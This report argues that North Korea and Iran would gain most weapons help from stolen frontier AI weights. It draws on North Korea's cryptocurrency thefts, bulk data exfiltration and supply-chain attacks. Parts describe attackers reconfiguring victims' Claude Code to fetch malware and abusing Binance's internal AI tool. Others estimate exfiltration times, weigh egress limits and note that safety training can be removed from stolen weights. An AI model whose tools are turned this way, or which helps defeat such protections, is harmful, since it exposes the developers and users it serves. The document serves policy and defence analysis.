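# North Korea and Iran as the states that stolen AI model weights would help most toward biological and chemical weapons

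## The argument and the terms it uses

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are stored in a very large file, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. AI companies, governments and outside researchers have argued for several years over how strongly to guard the weights of frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time), and against whom. A company can keep out ordinary criminals, but keeping out the cyber units of a determined state takes far more investment, so anyone who recommends it should explain what the extra effort prevents.

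The argument about biological and chemical weapons starts from the fact that a state can be good at stealing without being good at making weapons. North Korean hackers have carried out the largest known cryptocurrency thefts, but many outsiders, who know little about the country's biological weapons program, think the program is limited. Iran is a weaker example of the same mismatch. The claim is that, for biological weapons, the main reason to protect frontier weights from state attackers is the risk of theft by states like these, rather than by states with advanced weapons programs.

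### What a thief gets

RAND (2024), a study of AI security by the American research organisation, concentrated on weights because they are the product of almost everything expensive that goes into a model: the computing power, the training data and the engineers' accumulated techniques. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost and, by RAND's account, needs only two more things, the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND estimated that running the models of that time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, is harder to keep secret than the weights because it is small and many employees have to know it. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of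 its day leaked irreversibly.

Every request to a hosted model passes through computers that the developer runs, so its staff can watch for misuse, block requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. They can do none of this to a copy on someone else's machines. A stolen copy does keep the refusals that the model learned in training, but the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found that hostile users can remove a model's safeguards once they have its weights. The NTIA was writing about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and then cannot see the users, moderate use or recall the model. A developer has the same problems with a stolen copy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the developer's testers to assume that theft was possible and to measure dangerous abilities on versions of the model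 without the safety training.

As RAND put it, once anyone can download a model's weights, there is no value in securing particular copies. A state that wants AI help with weapons can therefore start with open-weight models, at no risk and almost no cost. Stealing a model is worthwhile only for what open-weight models cannot do.

### Uplift, and what to measure it against

Uplift is how much a model increases an actor's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the best help the actor would otherwise have. Its size depends largely on that alternative. In an invented example, a team has a 10% chance of success with textbooks and search engines, 30% with a free model, and 35% with a stolen frontier model. The stolen model adds 25 percentage points over the textbooks and search engines, but only the five points it adds over the free model result from the theft.

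Published thresholds mostly use the older baseline. In 2025 Anthropic compared what a novice could do with full access to a model against what the same person could do with the online resources of 2023, and its 2026 policy uses a similar baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This is a sensible way to measure how much danger AI as a whole has added, but not what protecting a particular model's weights achieves, because it credits the stolen model with help that anybody can now download. The NTIA faced the same problem when it considered whether to restrict the release of weights, and decided to count a risk only where future models would add to what already-released models make possible. The case for guarding weights against states also has to show that kind of added risk.

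### What the treaties forbid

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bars its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that peaceful purposes cannot justify, and from making weapons to deliver them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does the same for toxic chemicals, bans their use as weapons, and requires members to destroy their stocks. Only the chemical treaty has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects declared sites and can inspect others if a member demands it. Talks on a verification system for the biological treaty collapsed in 2001. Iran has joined both conventions and North Korea only the biological one, so treaty inspectors have no right to enter North Korean chemical plants, or to enter biological laboratories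 in either country to check for weapons work. Outsiders have to infer what happens at these sites from other evidence.

### The argument at its strongest

A state with an advanced weapons program already employs specialists who have the knowledge a model might supply. A stolen copy could save them time and perhaps help them find something they had missed, but it would seldom enable them to do something they could not do before.

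An expert adviser, by contrast, would help a terrorist cell enormously, which is why most companies' biological safety rules focus on people like this. But a poor group cannot break into a developer whose defences already hold against professional criminals. It will instead try to trick the public version of a model into helping, or download an open-weight one, and securing a developer's weights better would not prevent either.

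State-grade protection, meaning security that is supposed to stop theft by state cyber units, is therefore worth its cost only against attackers who can defeat weaker security. Among those attackers, the ones with few weapons experts gain the most weapons knowledge from a theft. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives another reason to expect a large gain, which is that working with an AI could be easier and less risky for a secret project than recruiting top-tier people. This applies especially to a closed country under sanctions, because it can hardly advertise for foreign scientists and any scientist it approaches might report the contact.

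Two objections could overturn this ranking. First, the reasoning assumes that a model replaces experts. If a model instead multiplies existing expertise, the teams that already know the most gain the most, and Russia or China moves to the top. Anthropic's 2025 description of dangerous help to state programs allowed for both possibilities. It included "novel weapons design", which might help a strong team most, and a dramatic lowering of technical barriers, which would matter more to a weak one. Second, the largest gain may not create the largest danger. A small improvement in a program that can make and deliver a weapon could be worse for the world than a big improvement in one that still cannot.

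### Six conditions

The argument holds for a given state only if all six of the following are true.

1. The state wants the weights. Indictments and intrusion reports identify what its hackers went after, and official doctrine and past conduct give some idea of its priorities. They say little about purpose. A state may want a frontier model for its own AI industry, for espionage or for money, and come to weapons later or never.

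2. It can take them. Traced thefts are the hardest evidence here, since money on a public ledger leaves a record that outsiders can check. Intrusion reports add detail on method, and RAND has rated attackers in five tiers of ability. But a record of stealing one kind of asset carries over only partly to another. RAND noted that the weights of frontier models run to terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to spot or prevent.

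3. It can run the model. RAND's half a cent per thousand tokens sounds like nothing, but it is an estimate of running cost. It does not settle whether a country under export controls can get the chips in the first place. Trade and sanctions records bear on this, as do technical estimates of how much hardware a given model requires.

4. It gains more than it would from freely available models. Controlled experiments with human participants are the most direct evidence, followed by evaluations in which testers put questions or tasks to a model. Both usually measure novices, or experts in friendly countries, and few compare a closed model with the best open-weight one. The comparison should also include the developer's own product, which a state could try to reach through false accounts.

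5. It turns the help into a weapon. Histories of earlier state programs show where those programs got stuck, and often the obstacle was tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing the work and that written instructions convey poorly. Intelligence assessments, accounts by defectors, satellite imagery and treaty records give a rough picture, at best, of what North Korea and Iran have now.

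6. It might use the weapon, or threaten to. Past attacks and official doctrine are almost all there is to go on. Karnofsky's account weakens this condition somewhat, because it also counts an inadvertent release among the dangers, and an accident does not depend on anyone's decision to attack.

A chain of conditions like this is easy to overrate, because each condition can look likely even when the whole chain is unlikely. If six independent conditions each have an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is only about one in four. These six are not independent, though. A state with the front companies and money for a large theft probably also has better ways of getting chips, so the second and third conditions tend to hold or fail together.

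### Who has argued this

Nobody appears to have published the whole argument. Karnofsky came closest in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute. He proposed six "tripwires", capabilities that should trigger burdensome precautions if a model acquires them. One is the ability to raise several "moderately resourced" state chemical or biological weapons programs to the level that a well-resourced team of top experts could reach in 2023. He thought developers would then have to protect the model's weights against theft attempts supported by state programs. To test for the capability, he suggested giving the model to people about as skilled as the staff of a second-tier program and setting them harmless tasks that would ordinarily require a top specialist. As a precedent he cited the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory asked recent physics PhDs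 to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

That covers the fourth condition well and touches the second and fifth. But Karnofsky did not name North Korea or Iran, or claim that such states matter more than advanced ones. He also gave a separate reason to stop states from stealing models, which is that stealing one able to automate AI research would let a country far behind in AI catch up. He called his proposals a sketch, and disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

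Anthropic adopted similar language in March 2025. Its policy set a threshold at the ability to substantially uplift "moderately resourced state programs", which it defined as bringing people with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. The company expected this to require its fourth level of safeguards, which was to include protection against theft by states. In 2025 it activated its third level for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes that level as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers". The third level did not cover state programs that target the company specifically. The policy used the fourth condition to justify this weaker protection, stating that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those programs' ability to do harm.

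The wording no longer mentions the states. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead describes a "well-resourced team" with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs, which could use a model to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Either a weak state program or a rich private group would fit that description. For such a model, the policy recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at RAND's fourth level, though Anthropic says it cannot commit to doing so alone. The policy recommends the same level for models that automate research in fields such as AI and weapons development, where it does mention users "backed by top-tier states". Anthropic has judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 falls short of the biological and chemical threshold. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*,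 warned that the human testing behind this judgment may have involved fewer than ten experts.

Other writers have made parts of this argument. In Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that new weapons of mass destruction invented with advanced AI would spread to "dozens of rogue states" if the weights were not secure. But his main worry was China, and he mentioned North Korea chiefly to show how poor the laboratories' security was. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, said in a February 2025 interview, reported in the BBC's *Ex-Google boss fears for AI 'Bin Laden scenario'*, that "North Korea, or Iran, or even Russia" could misuse AI to make biological weapons. He feared that they would adopt and misuse the technology, which they could do without stealing weights.

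Recorded Future's *Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI* comes closest to this argument on who would steal the weights. The security company complains that debate over access to AI focuses on the United States and China and overlooks North Korea, the state with the clearest financial motive to get better models. Its concern is that North Korea would steal more cryptocurrency and spend the proceeds on missiles. If the company is right, this supports the first condition but does little to support the fifth, because North Korea would have good reason to take a frontier model even if nobody in its government had thought of using it for biology.

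Most arguments for protecting model weights against states rest on other grounds. RAND appealed to national security in general and to the possibility of high-priority operations by states, without singling out those with weak weapons programs. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* is about Chinese hackers. When companies write about biology, they usually have novices in mind. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an emerging consensus on "non-expert uplift" as the threshold for biological safety. Novices without state backing are the least able to steal the weights, so a threshold based on them gives little reason to pay for defences against a state.

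## North Korea's traced thefts of digital assets

The best evidence that North Korea can break into well-defended companies is its record of stealing cryptocurrency. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* attributes 100 thefts since 2017 to state-backed hackers. Almost half of the $12.8 billion came from one exchange, Binance, on one evening in October 2026. TRM Labs sells tracing services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but outsiders can check much of its work.

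### How investigators follow the money

Every cryptocurrency transfer is recorded on a public ledger, the blockchain, with the sum, the time, and the sending and receiving addresses. An address is like an account number with no name attached, and whoever holds its private key, a long secret number, can spend the funds in it. After a theft, investigators follow the money from the victim's addresses to each later one. Thieves try to evade them by splitting the money into small sums, swapping it for other currencies, and moving it between blockchains. In one earlier case, the FBI tracked about 1,580 bitcoin, worth more than $40 million, to six addresses, according to Blockworks' *FBI flags imminent sale of $40M in stolen crypto funds*.

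Tracing the stolen money through the ledger is reliable because anyone with a copy can repeat it. Naming the thief is harder because the ledger does not show who holds a key. Investigators look for money from a new theft mixing with money from an old one, for familiar laundering methods, and for malware or false identities known from earlier break-ins. Governments can also use secret intelligence, which they seldom publish.

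The FBI's public notices blame North Korea for thefts but give very little of the reasoning. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to "TraderTraitor", the bureau's name for this North Korean activity, and lists about 50 addresses for companies to block. After the Binance theft, the FBI published about 500 addresses, according to El Balad's *مكتب التحقيقات الفيدرالي يتّهم كوريا الشمالية بسرقة 6 مليارات دولار*. The lists help companies stop the money from moving, but they don't explain how the FBI knows that North Koreans control the addresses.

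North Korea denies the thefts. In March 2026 its foreign ministry dismissed American accusations of cybercrime as "absurd slander", according to Financial Express' *What is TraderTraitor?* (2026). After the Binance theft, Kim Jong Un's sister called the FBI's claim a "grave political provocation". *Choson Sinbo*, the newspaper of a pro-Pyongyang association of Koreans in Japan, objected that the FBI had not said how it identified the people controlling the wallets or what tied them to North Korea, according to HeadTopics' *바이낸스 해킹 주범 북한, AI 해킹 기술 '정착' 단계 진입*.

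That is a fair description of what the FBI has published, but it is a weak reason to doubt the overall finding. The FBI (2024) attributed one large theft to North Korea jointly with Japan's National Police Agency, and several competing companies have reached the same conclusion about others. The companies' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all use the same ledger and can see one another's published labels. Even so, it would be surprising if more than one government had been wrong across years of cases. The attribution to North Korea as a state is very probably right for the largest thefts, and less certain for some of the smaller ones in TRM's hundred.

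Attribution to particular people is much weaker. The FBI named no individuals in the Binance case, and IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026) points out that the FBI's use of one label for both Bybit and Binance does not establish that the same people carried out both. A group of 11 countries that monitors sanctions against North Korea describes TraderTraitor as a state unit that originated in the country's spy agency, according to Financial Express. The unit may have only a dozen or so members, out of a hacking force of thousands, experts said in The Straits Times' *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills*. Outsiders estimated the size of this secret unit, so the figure could easily be wrong.

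### The largest thefts

The earliest of the five thefts that make up most of TRM's total took place in March 2022. Hackers deceived an employee of the company behind Ronin, a blockchain built for an online game, and took about $620 million. The company noticed six days later, after a user could not withdraw money.

The theft from DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese exchange, began in March 2024, when a hacker posing as a recruiter persuaded a target to download a malicious file disguised as a pre-employment test, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Blames North Korea for $308M Cryptocurrency Hack as Losses Surge* (2024). About two months later, the hackers took 4,502.9 bitcoin, worth $308 million.

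On 21 February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit in a single operation, the largest theft of digital assets on record at the time. *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* (Gerut, 2026) traced the break-in to a developer's laptop at one of Bybit's suppliers, so Bybit's security had depended on the supplier's. By the time the FBI issued its notice about the theft, the hackers had already dispersed some of the money across thousands of blockchain addresses.

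In April 2026 hackers robbed two more cryptocurrency businesses, Drift and KelpDAO. Drift called the theft "an attack six months in the making", with preparations dating to autumn 2025. It blamed North Korea with medium confidence, partly on blockchain evidence. The Hacker News reported that Drift named a different group from TraderTraitor, one that researchers also connect to a 2023 attack on customers of the phone software company 3CX. If Drift is right, more than one North Korean group has the skills for a long operation. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, attributes much of the damage in the first four months of 2026 to the two April thefts. She also mentions research describing weeks of manipulation and face-to-face meetings with targets in recent attacks.

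Another large theft followed in September 2026. Euronews' *North Korean hackers suspected in €332.8m crypto heist* (2026) described North Korea's role as suspected, and Euronews' Italian edition named the victim as the exchange Bitget. TRM lists the Bitget theft among North Korea's five largest, and its headline figures do not mark the attribution as uncertain.

The Binance theft is the best documented because the company published an account of it within a week. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the first attempt came in June. An engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing software, while trying to install an AI coding tool. Binance's security staff noticed something wrong, replaced his computer and changed the affected credentials, but the attackers had already learned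 his job and who worked with him.

In September the attackers approached a second engineer, this time through a genuine job site. *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer* (2026) describes his video meeting with the supposed chief executive of an invented company, after which he downloaded a coding assignment that contained malware. On 20 October the attackers used his computer and an AI tool Binance had built for its staff to take control of two wallet engineers' machines. One of those machines had a permission that eventually let them reach the system that approves withdrawals.

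They used it on 29 October. In one batch, five Binance wallets sent more than 233 million units of the currency XRP to the attackers between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, according to NDTV Profit's *Binance Hack*. The last transfer came at 23:56. TRM estimates that about $6.36 billion left the exchange, most of it in about 20 minutes. That is nearly a fifth of North Korea's estimated annual economic output, according to the Straits Times article.

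The campaign lasted almost five months, but the attackers had access to Binance for only part of that time. Binance closed the opening they made in June. They made the one that led to the theft in September, and controlled the wallet engineers' machines for only the last nine days. This account comes from a preliminary report by Binance, which has reasons to present the attack as sophisticated. An earlier Binance statement mentioned only one engineer's laptop.

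### What the thefts have in common

In most of these cases the hackers first looked for the few employees who could approve payments or change the systems that approved them, then spent weeks or months gaining their trust. Nick Carlsen, an investigator at TRM, said in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times that "their bread and butter is the human part".

A false job offer is particularly useful because it gives a stranger an ordinary reason to ask what an engineer works on and to send him code to run. An engineer quietly looking for another job also has a reason not to tell his employer about the interview, so the people best placed to recognise the trick may never hear of it.

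Attackers also get in through suppliers. Bybit's loss began at an outside company, and the first attack on Binance used a tampered copy of software that engineers commonly install. A company that spends heavily on its own security can still be attacked through code that others wrote.

The slow part ends when the hackers have the access they need. At Binance they never obtained the private keys and didn't need them, because the company's own systems signed the withdrawals, as a security specialist explained in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026). From then on, the hackers had to move the money before anyone could freeze it.

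Binance says it also stopped 57 attacks in 2026 that it suspected were North Korean. Other companies rarely publish such numbers, so the list of large thefts leaves out most failed attempts and cannot be used to estimate the odds that any one attempt will work. It does show that the hackers can fail often and still steal large sums.

### Reconciling the totals

TRM's figures depend heavily on one theft, from Binance on an evening in October 2026. TRM attributes $7.4 billion of thefts to North Korea in 2026, which leaves about $5.4 billion for the nine years before. Without Binance, the 2026 figure falls to about $1 billion, including Drift, KelpDAO, Bitget and all the smaller thefts. Chainalysis, a competing tracing company, counted $2.02 billion for 2025, according to Infobae's *Ocho grupos de hackers de Corea del Norte usan IA para atacar* (2026). 2026 would therefore probably have looked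 like a decline without the Binance theft. The five largest thefts account for $9.1 billion of TRM's total, and the other 95 average about $39 million each.

North Korea's share of all cryptocurrency theft also depends on the Binance theft. TRM puts the share at 85% for 2026 so far, up from 7% in 2020, while Chainalysis puts it at 89%. Neither percentage establishes a steady trend, since TRM's figure would fall to a little under half without Binance. TRM's numbers imply worldwide losses of about $8.7 billion, so the four-point gap between the two companies is roughly $350 million. They could differ by that much if one of them blamed North Korea for a single additional theft about the size of Bitget's, or if they counted other criminals' thefts differently.

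Both companies sell tracing services, so a larger perceived threat is good for their business. This incentive is a reason for caution about the hundred or so attributions behind the totals, which outsiders cannot easily audit individually. It matters less for the largest thefts, where the victim has confirmed the loss and the FBI has named the same culprit.

North Korea also steals much more than it can spend. Some cryptocurrencies have an issuer that can freeze them. After the Binance theft, issuers and the administrators of one blockchain froze nearly $2.7 billion, by TRM's count. Binance puts the amount frozen or intercepted at $2.85 billion. Elliptic, a third tracing company, agrees with Binance's figure and puts it at 44% of the total, according to CoinTurk's *Elliptic, Binance saldırısında yapay zeka izi bulunmadığını açıkladı*.

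The estimates differ more on how much the hackers still have. TRM said on 30 October that they held $2.4 billion in currencies that nobody can freeze. That sum and the frozen money together leave about $1.3 billion of the theft unaccounted for. Elliptic later found $3.28 billion in more than 950 wallets, which closes most of the gap. TRM's figure is most likely lower because it published within a day, while the money was still moving. The hackers probably kept somewhat more than $3 billion, which they still had to launder.

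Some news reports confused Binance's announcement that it had "replenished" 98% of the affected assets with recovery of the stolen assets. Binance bought replacements with its own money so that customers would lose nothing, which did not reduce the thieves' holdings.

### Whether AI helped

Several experts told Bloomberg that AI had probably contributed to North Korea's recent thefts. Carlsen pointed to new techniques, and others to the speed and precision of the attacks. Constantin stresses that nobody has confirmed that AI was involved.

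Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) cannot settle the question for Binance, because it covers North Korean hacking in general and was published at 16:00 UTC on 29 October, about four hours before the earliest transfers that NDTV Profit lists. Microsoft placed eight groups on a four-stage scale of AI use and put three of them at the top, including Jade Sleet, its name for TraderTraitor. It also concluded that people still direct the operations, according to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026).

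Some of Microsoft's evidence that the hackers use generative AI is indirect. Between 8 and 12 June, Jade Sleet posed as recruiters for a fake company and then for two more, each with its own websites and social media profiles. Microsoft inferred the use of AI from this pace, which is plausible, though a well-staffed team with good templates might work as fast. Microsoft also found more than 100 bait documents from another group, and their metadata showed that the hackers had produced dozens within minutes, which is harder to explain without AI or some other automation.

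Two outside specialists told The National the day after the Binance theft that there was no sign of AI in it, before Binance had published its account. Elliptic later found that the thieves had laundered the money through about 20 automated services in less than three days, but had often resubmitted the same failed transaction unchanged. Elliptic reasoned that a capable AI agent would have tried another route, and that the pattern looked more like scripts under human supervision. It could not tell whether people had chosen the services. This evidence does not show whether the thieves used AI in the months before the theft, when it would have been most useful for writing to engineers and inventing employers.

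The attackers certainly used the victim's own AI tools. Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among their methods, as The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reported. An assistant that can act on many employees' machines is also useful to an intruder who has taken over one of those machines. AI developers give their own staff similar tools, so they have the same weakness.

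The firmest evidence of hackers using AI themselves comes from a smaller case. The security company Expel described a group that had infected 2,726 software developers' computers and collected data from 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets. Expel attributed the group to North Korea. The wallets held up to $12 million in the first quarter of 2026, though Expel could not confirm how much the group had withdrawn. The hackers used commercial products, ChatGPT and the coding tool Cursor, without stealing a model. They left their written instructions exposed, so their use of AI did not have to be inferred from how fast they worked. According to Infobae, Expel researcher Marcus Hutchins told *Wired* that AI lets North Korea's less skilled workers run successful campaigns.

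### How far the record applies to model weights

These thefts bear most directly on the second of the six conditions set out earlier, that the state can take the weights. They are strong evidence that North Korean hackers can get into a rich technology company by deceiving its engineers. The most informative case is Binance, which caught the first attack and responded sensibly but still lost the money, because the hackers used what they had learned in June to find a better target in September. An AI developer that discovers one intrusion should expect the same hackers to try again, using a list of its staff to choose targets.

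Stealing model weights differs greatly from stealing cryptocurrency in the final step. A cryptocurrency thief only needs a system to approve a few short messages and can then move billions of dollars in minutes, while a thief of frontier weights has to transfer terabytes before the developer cuts the connection. North Korea's fast cryptocurrency thefts are therefore weak evidence of whether its hackers could steal weights this way.

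The thefts also don't show that North Korea's hackers can keep a theft secret. Missing money comes to light when customers try to withdraw it, and the Ronin theft went unnoticed for six days, which was unusually long. The hackers plan for discovery and try to stay ahead of it. They have shown that they can remain unnoticed before a theft, since they controlled one Binance engineer's computer for weeks. To copy a model, they would also have to remain unnoticed throughout the transfer.

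Once stolen, model weights would be harder to recover than cryptocurrency, and the theft would be harder to detect. Issuers froze more than two-fifths of the money from Binance within days, but nobody could freeze a file on a computer in Pyongyang. Cryptocurrency thefts are easier to document because each one leaves money missing from somebody's accounts and a trail on a public ledger. A stolen model would leave no such trail, and the developer would still have its own copy, with nothing missing to alert it. The lack of any known North Korean theft of frontier weights is therefore weaker evidence that none has happened than a similar lack would be for cryptocurrency.

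## What intrusion reports show about North Korea's ability to copy model weights

North Korean hackers steal documents in bulk, and South Korean and American investigators have published how much they took and how long they had access. Those reports are more useful than North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts, which are a poor guide to whether it could get a file as large as a frontier model out of a company's network. Events in 2026 also give some idea of how close the hackers have come to AI developers.

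### Coins and weights

The private key to a Bitcoin address is only 32 bytes long, so a thief can copy it instantly without noticeably changing the volume of network traffic. Sometimes a thief can steal funds without any secret, by obtaining a false approval. With either method, the thief gets the money immediately.

Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, so this estimate assumes one trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers). Stored at one byte each, they take up about one terabyte. Sending that much data takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, or a little over two hours on a connection ten times as fast. Storing each parameter in two bytes doubles both times.

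Defenders have the whole time it takes to copy the weights to notice the theft. Even a late discovery can keep the thieves from getting a working model, because an incomplete copy is nearly useless: a model won't run on half of its weights. Stolen design drawings are still valuable when half of them are missing.

Data centres have connections much faster than 100 megabits a second, so the size of the file protects it only if the developer limits how much data can leave. A strict limit is practical because the text that a model writes takes up very little space. A machine that produces 10,000 tokens a second, at roughly four bytes each, sends out about 3.5 gigabytes a day. If the developer set the limit at that amount, an intruder on the machine would need more than nine months to copy one terabyte, and would have to block every answer to customers during that time. Copying from 100 such machines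 would take only three days, so the developer also has to watch the total leaving all of them. Developers also routinely move weights between their own data centres, and a thief could try to hide a copy among those transfers.

Delay also makes the stolen model less valuable, because a model that takes a year to copy is a year out of date by the time the thief has all of it.

### Thefts of data in bulk

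North Korean hackers took 1,014 gigabytes of data from a South Korean court computer network between 7 January 2021 and 9 February 2023, according to a joint investigation by South Korea's police, prosecutors and intelligence service described in Daum News' *North Korean hackers stole 1,014GB of data from South*. The investigators thought Lazarus, a group also blamed for cryptocurrency thefts, was probably responsible. Malware sent the data to eight servers, four of them in South Korea, TRT World reported. Traffic to a domestic server probably looks less suspicious than traffic to a foreign one.

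The court knew about the intrusion but missed the loss of a terabyte of data. It found malware on its network and deleted it. When the press reported in November 2023 that North Korea was responsible, the court replied that it had found no leak of documents, according to Daum News' *A year later, top court finally admits North may have hacked*. Investigators could later identify only 0.5% of the stolen data, or about five gigabytes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Court Computer Network Breached by North Korean Hackers*.

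That theft averaged only 1.3 gigabytes a day. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take about two years.

The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) of Rim Jong Hyok describes a much faster theft. It alleges that he worked for the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main military intelligence agency, which runs a hacking unit that researchers call Andariel. In about April 2022, he and his co-conspirators allegedly broke into the network of a defence company in Oregon, stayed for more than a month, and took over three terabytes of compressed data. If they spread the copying over 30 days, they averaged about 100 gigabytes a day, which needs a connection of only about nine megabits a second. At that rate, they could copy a one-terabyte model in ten days.

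The table compares these two thefts with three others from the indictment. The daily averages are simple division.

| Victim | Data taken | Time with access | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean court network | 1,014 GB | 25 months | 1.3 GB |
| Oregon defence company | over 3,000 GB | over one month | about 100 GB |
| Massachusetts defence company | over 30 GB | several months | well under 1 GB |
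| Portal of NASA's inspector general | over 17 GB | over three months | about 0.2 GB |
| Robins Air Force Base | over 1 GB | over ten days | about 0.1 GB |

The averages don't measure how fast the hackers could have sent data, since they may have sent it in bursts. A small total may only mean that the network held little the hackers wanted. The indictment's figures are also allegations, and a trial is unlikely to test them because Rim lived in North Korea.

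Other South Korean cases suggest that victims often fail to notice. Police found that three North Korean groups had broken into ten defence companies over about 18 months, and that the companies did not know until the authorities began investigating, according to Daum News' *South Korean defense companies hacked by North*. In another investigation, Seoul police concluded that Andariel had stolen 1.2 terabytes from victims including defence companies, research institutes and pharmaceutical companies. The Record reported that some of the victims were unaware of the theft. The pharmaceutical thefts show that North Korean hackers take an interest in biology and chemistry, but stealing a drug company's files is not evidence of a weapons purpose.

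North Korean hackers can copy a file the size of a frontier model out of some networks without the owner noticing. Those networks were probably much easier targets than a frontier developer's. The Justice Department says Rim's group typically got in through known flaws that the victims had not yet fixed, and the data it took from American victims was unclassified. No public case involves a victim known to have strictly limited its outgoing data, so the cases don't show whether the hackers could defeat such a limit.

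### How close the hackers have come to AI developers

For about three hours on 31 March 2026, anyone who installed the newest version of Axios, a free software package that helps programs communicate over the web, also installed malware. The two affected release lines usually have more than 100 million and 83 million downloads a week, according to Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*. These Google researchers attributed the attack to a North Korean group they call UNC1069, because the attack used an updated version of the group's malware and servers that overlapped with those from its earlier attacks.

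An automated job that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications downloaded and ran the malicious version of the package, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). The job had access to the digital certificate that lets users' computers tell OpenAI's real applications from fakes. OpenAI concluded from the timing of the job's steps that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway. OpenAI also hired an outside investigation firm, and said it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its systems or intellectual property, or altered its software.

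This may be the closest that North Korean hackers are publicly known to have come to a frontier developer's internal systems. The attackers could have used the certificate to deceive users by disguising malware as an OpenAI product, but it would not have let them into the systems that hold the model weights. Nothing suggests that they were targeting OpenAI. They had tampered with a package that a huge number of organisations use, and may not have known that OpenAI was among them.

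The incident is more worrying as an example of how easily malicious code gets in. OpenAI traced the problem to a setting that accepted new versions of the package automatically, with no waiting period in which someone might discover malicious code. It then began adding controls such as waiting periods across the company, but in May 2026 another attack of the same type infected two employees' computers that did not yet have them. This time the malware took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). OpenAI did not attribute that attack to North Korea, and again found no evidence that anyone had compromised its intellectual property. But the attack got further than the one through Axios, which suggests that North Korean hackers using the same method might too.

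In July 2026, Amazon attributed the compromise of four open-source packages, including Axios, to a single North Korean group, with medium confidence. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* describes a small operation in March 2025 that was probably a trial run, followed by attacks on two popular packages that September and on Axios six months later. In the three larger attacks, the hackers deceived a trusted maintainer of the package, much as they deceive engineers at cryptocurrency companies. The September attacks affected roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours, according to the security company Wiz. Attacks this broad will probably give the group access to computers at AI developers again by accident, and what it does next depends on whether its hackers notice whose computers they have reached.

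In November 2026, Google reported a newer method. Suspected North Korean hackers had broken into several cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe and used the victims' own AI coding assistants against them (Reddy, 2026, *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*). They changed the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so that it fetched malware when an employee started it (Hindustan Times, *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*). Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* identifies the group as UNC1069, which Google blames for the Axios attack. The hackers altered files on the victims' systems, and the reports do not describe any intrusion at Anthropic. But the method could also work against AI developers, whose engineers use coding assistants heavily.

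Frontier weights sit in data centres, so a thief who broke into an engineer's computer would still have to get from there into the cloud. At least one North Korean group has done this at another kind of company. In 2025, hackers whom Google identified, with moderate confidence, as TraderTraitor tricked a cryptocurrency firm's developer into downloading a file on a personal device. The developer transferred it to a work computer, and from there the hackers got into the firm's cloud systems. They then collected more credentials until they could change customers' accounts and steal millions of dollars in cryptocurrency (The Hacker News, *UNC4899 Breached Crypto Firm After Developer AirDropped Trojanized File to Work Device*, 2026). A thief of weights would have to copy out far more data than these hackers did.

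North Korea also gets its people hired at US companies. The Justice Department has charged members of a scheme that allegedly used the identities of more than 80 Americans to obtain remote jobs at more than 100 US companies between about 2021 and October 2024. The employers included several Fortune 500 companies and a defence contractor with a security clearance. Prosecutors also said that overseas workers had obtained export-controlled data from a Californian contractor that develops AI-powered military equipment. That contractor does not develop frontier models, and there appears to be no public case of such a worker at a company that does.

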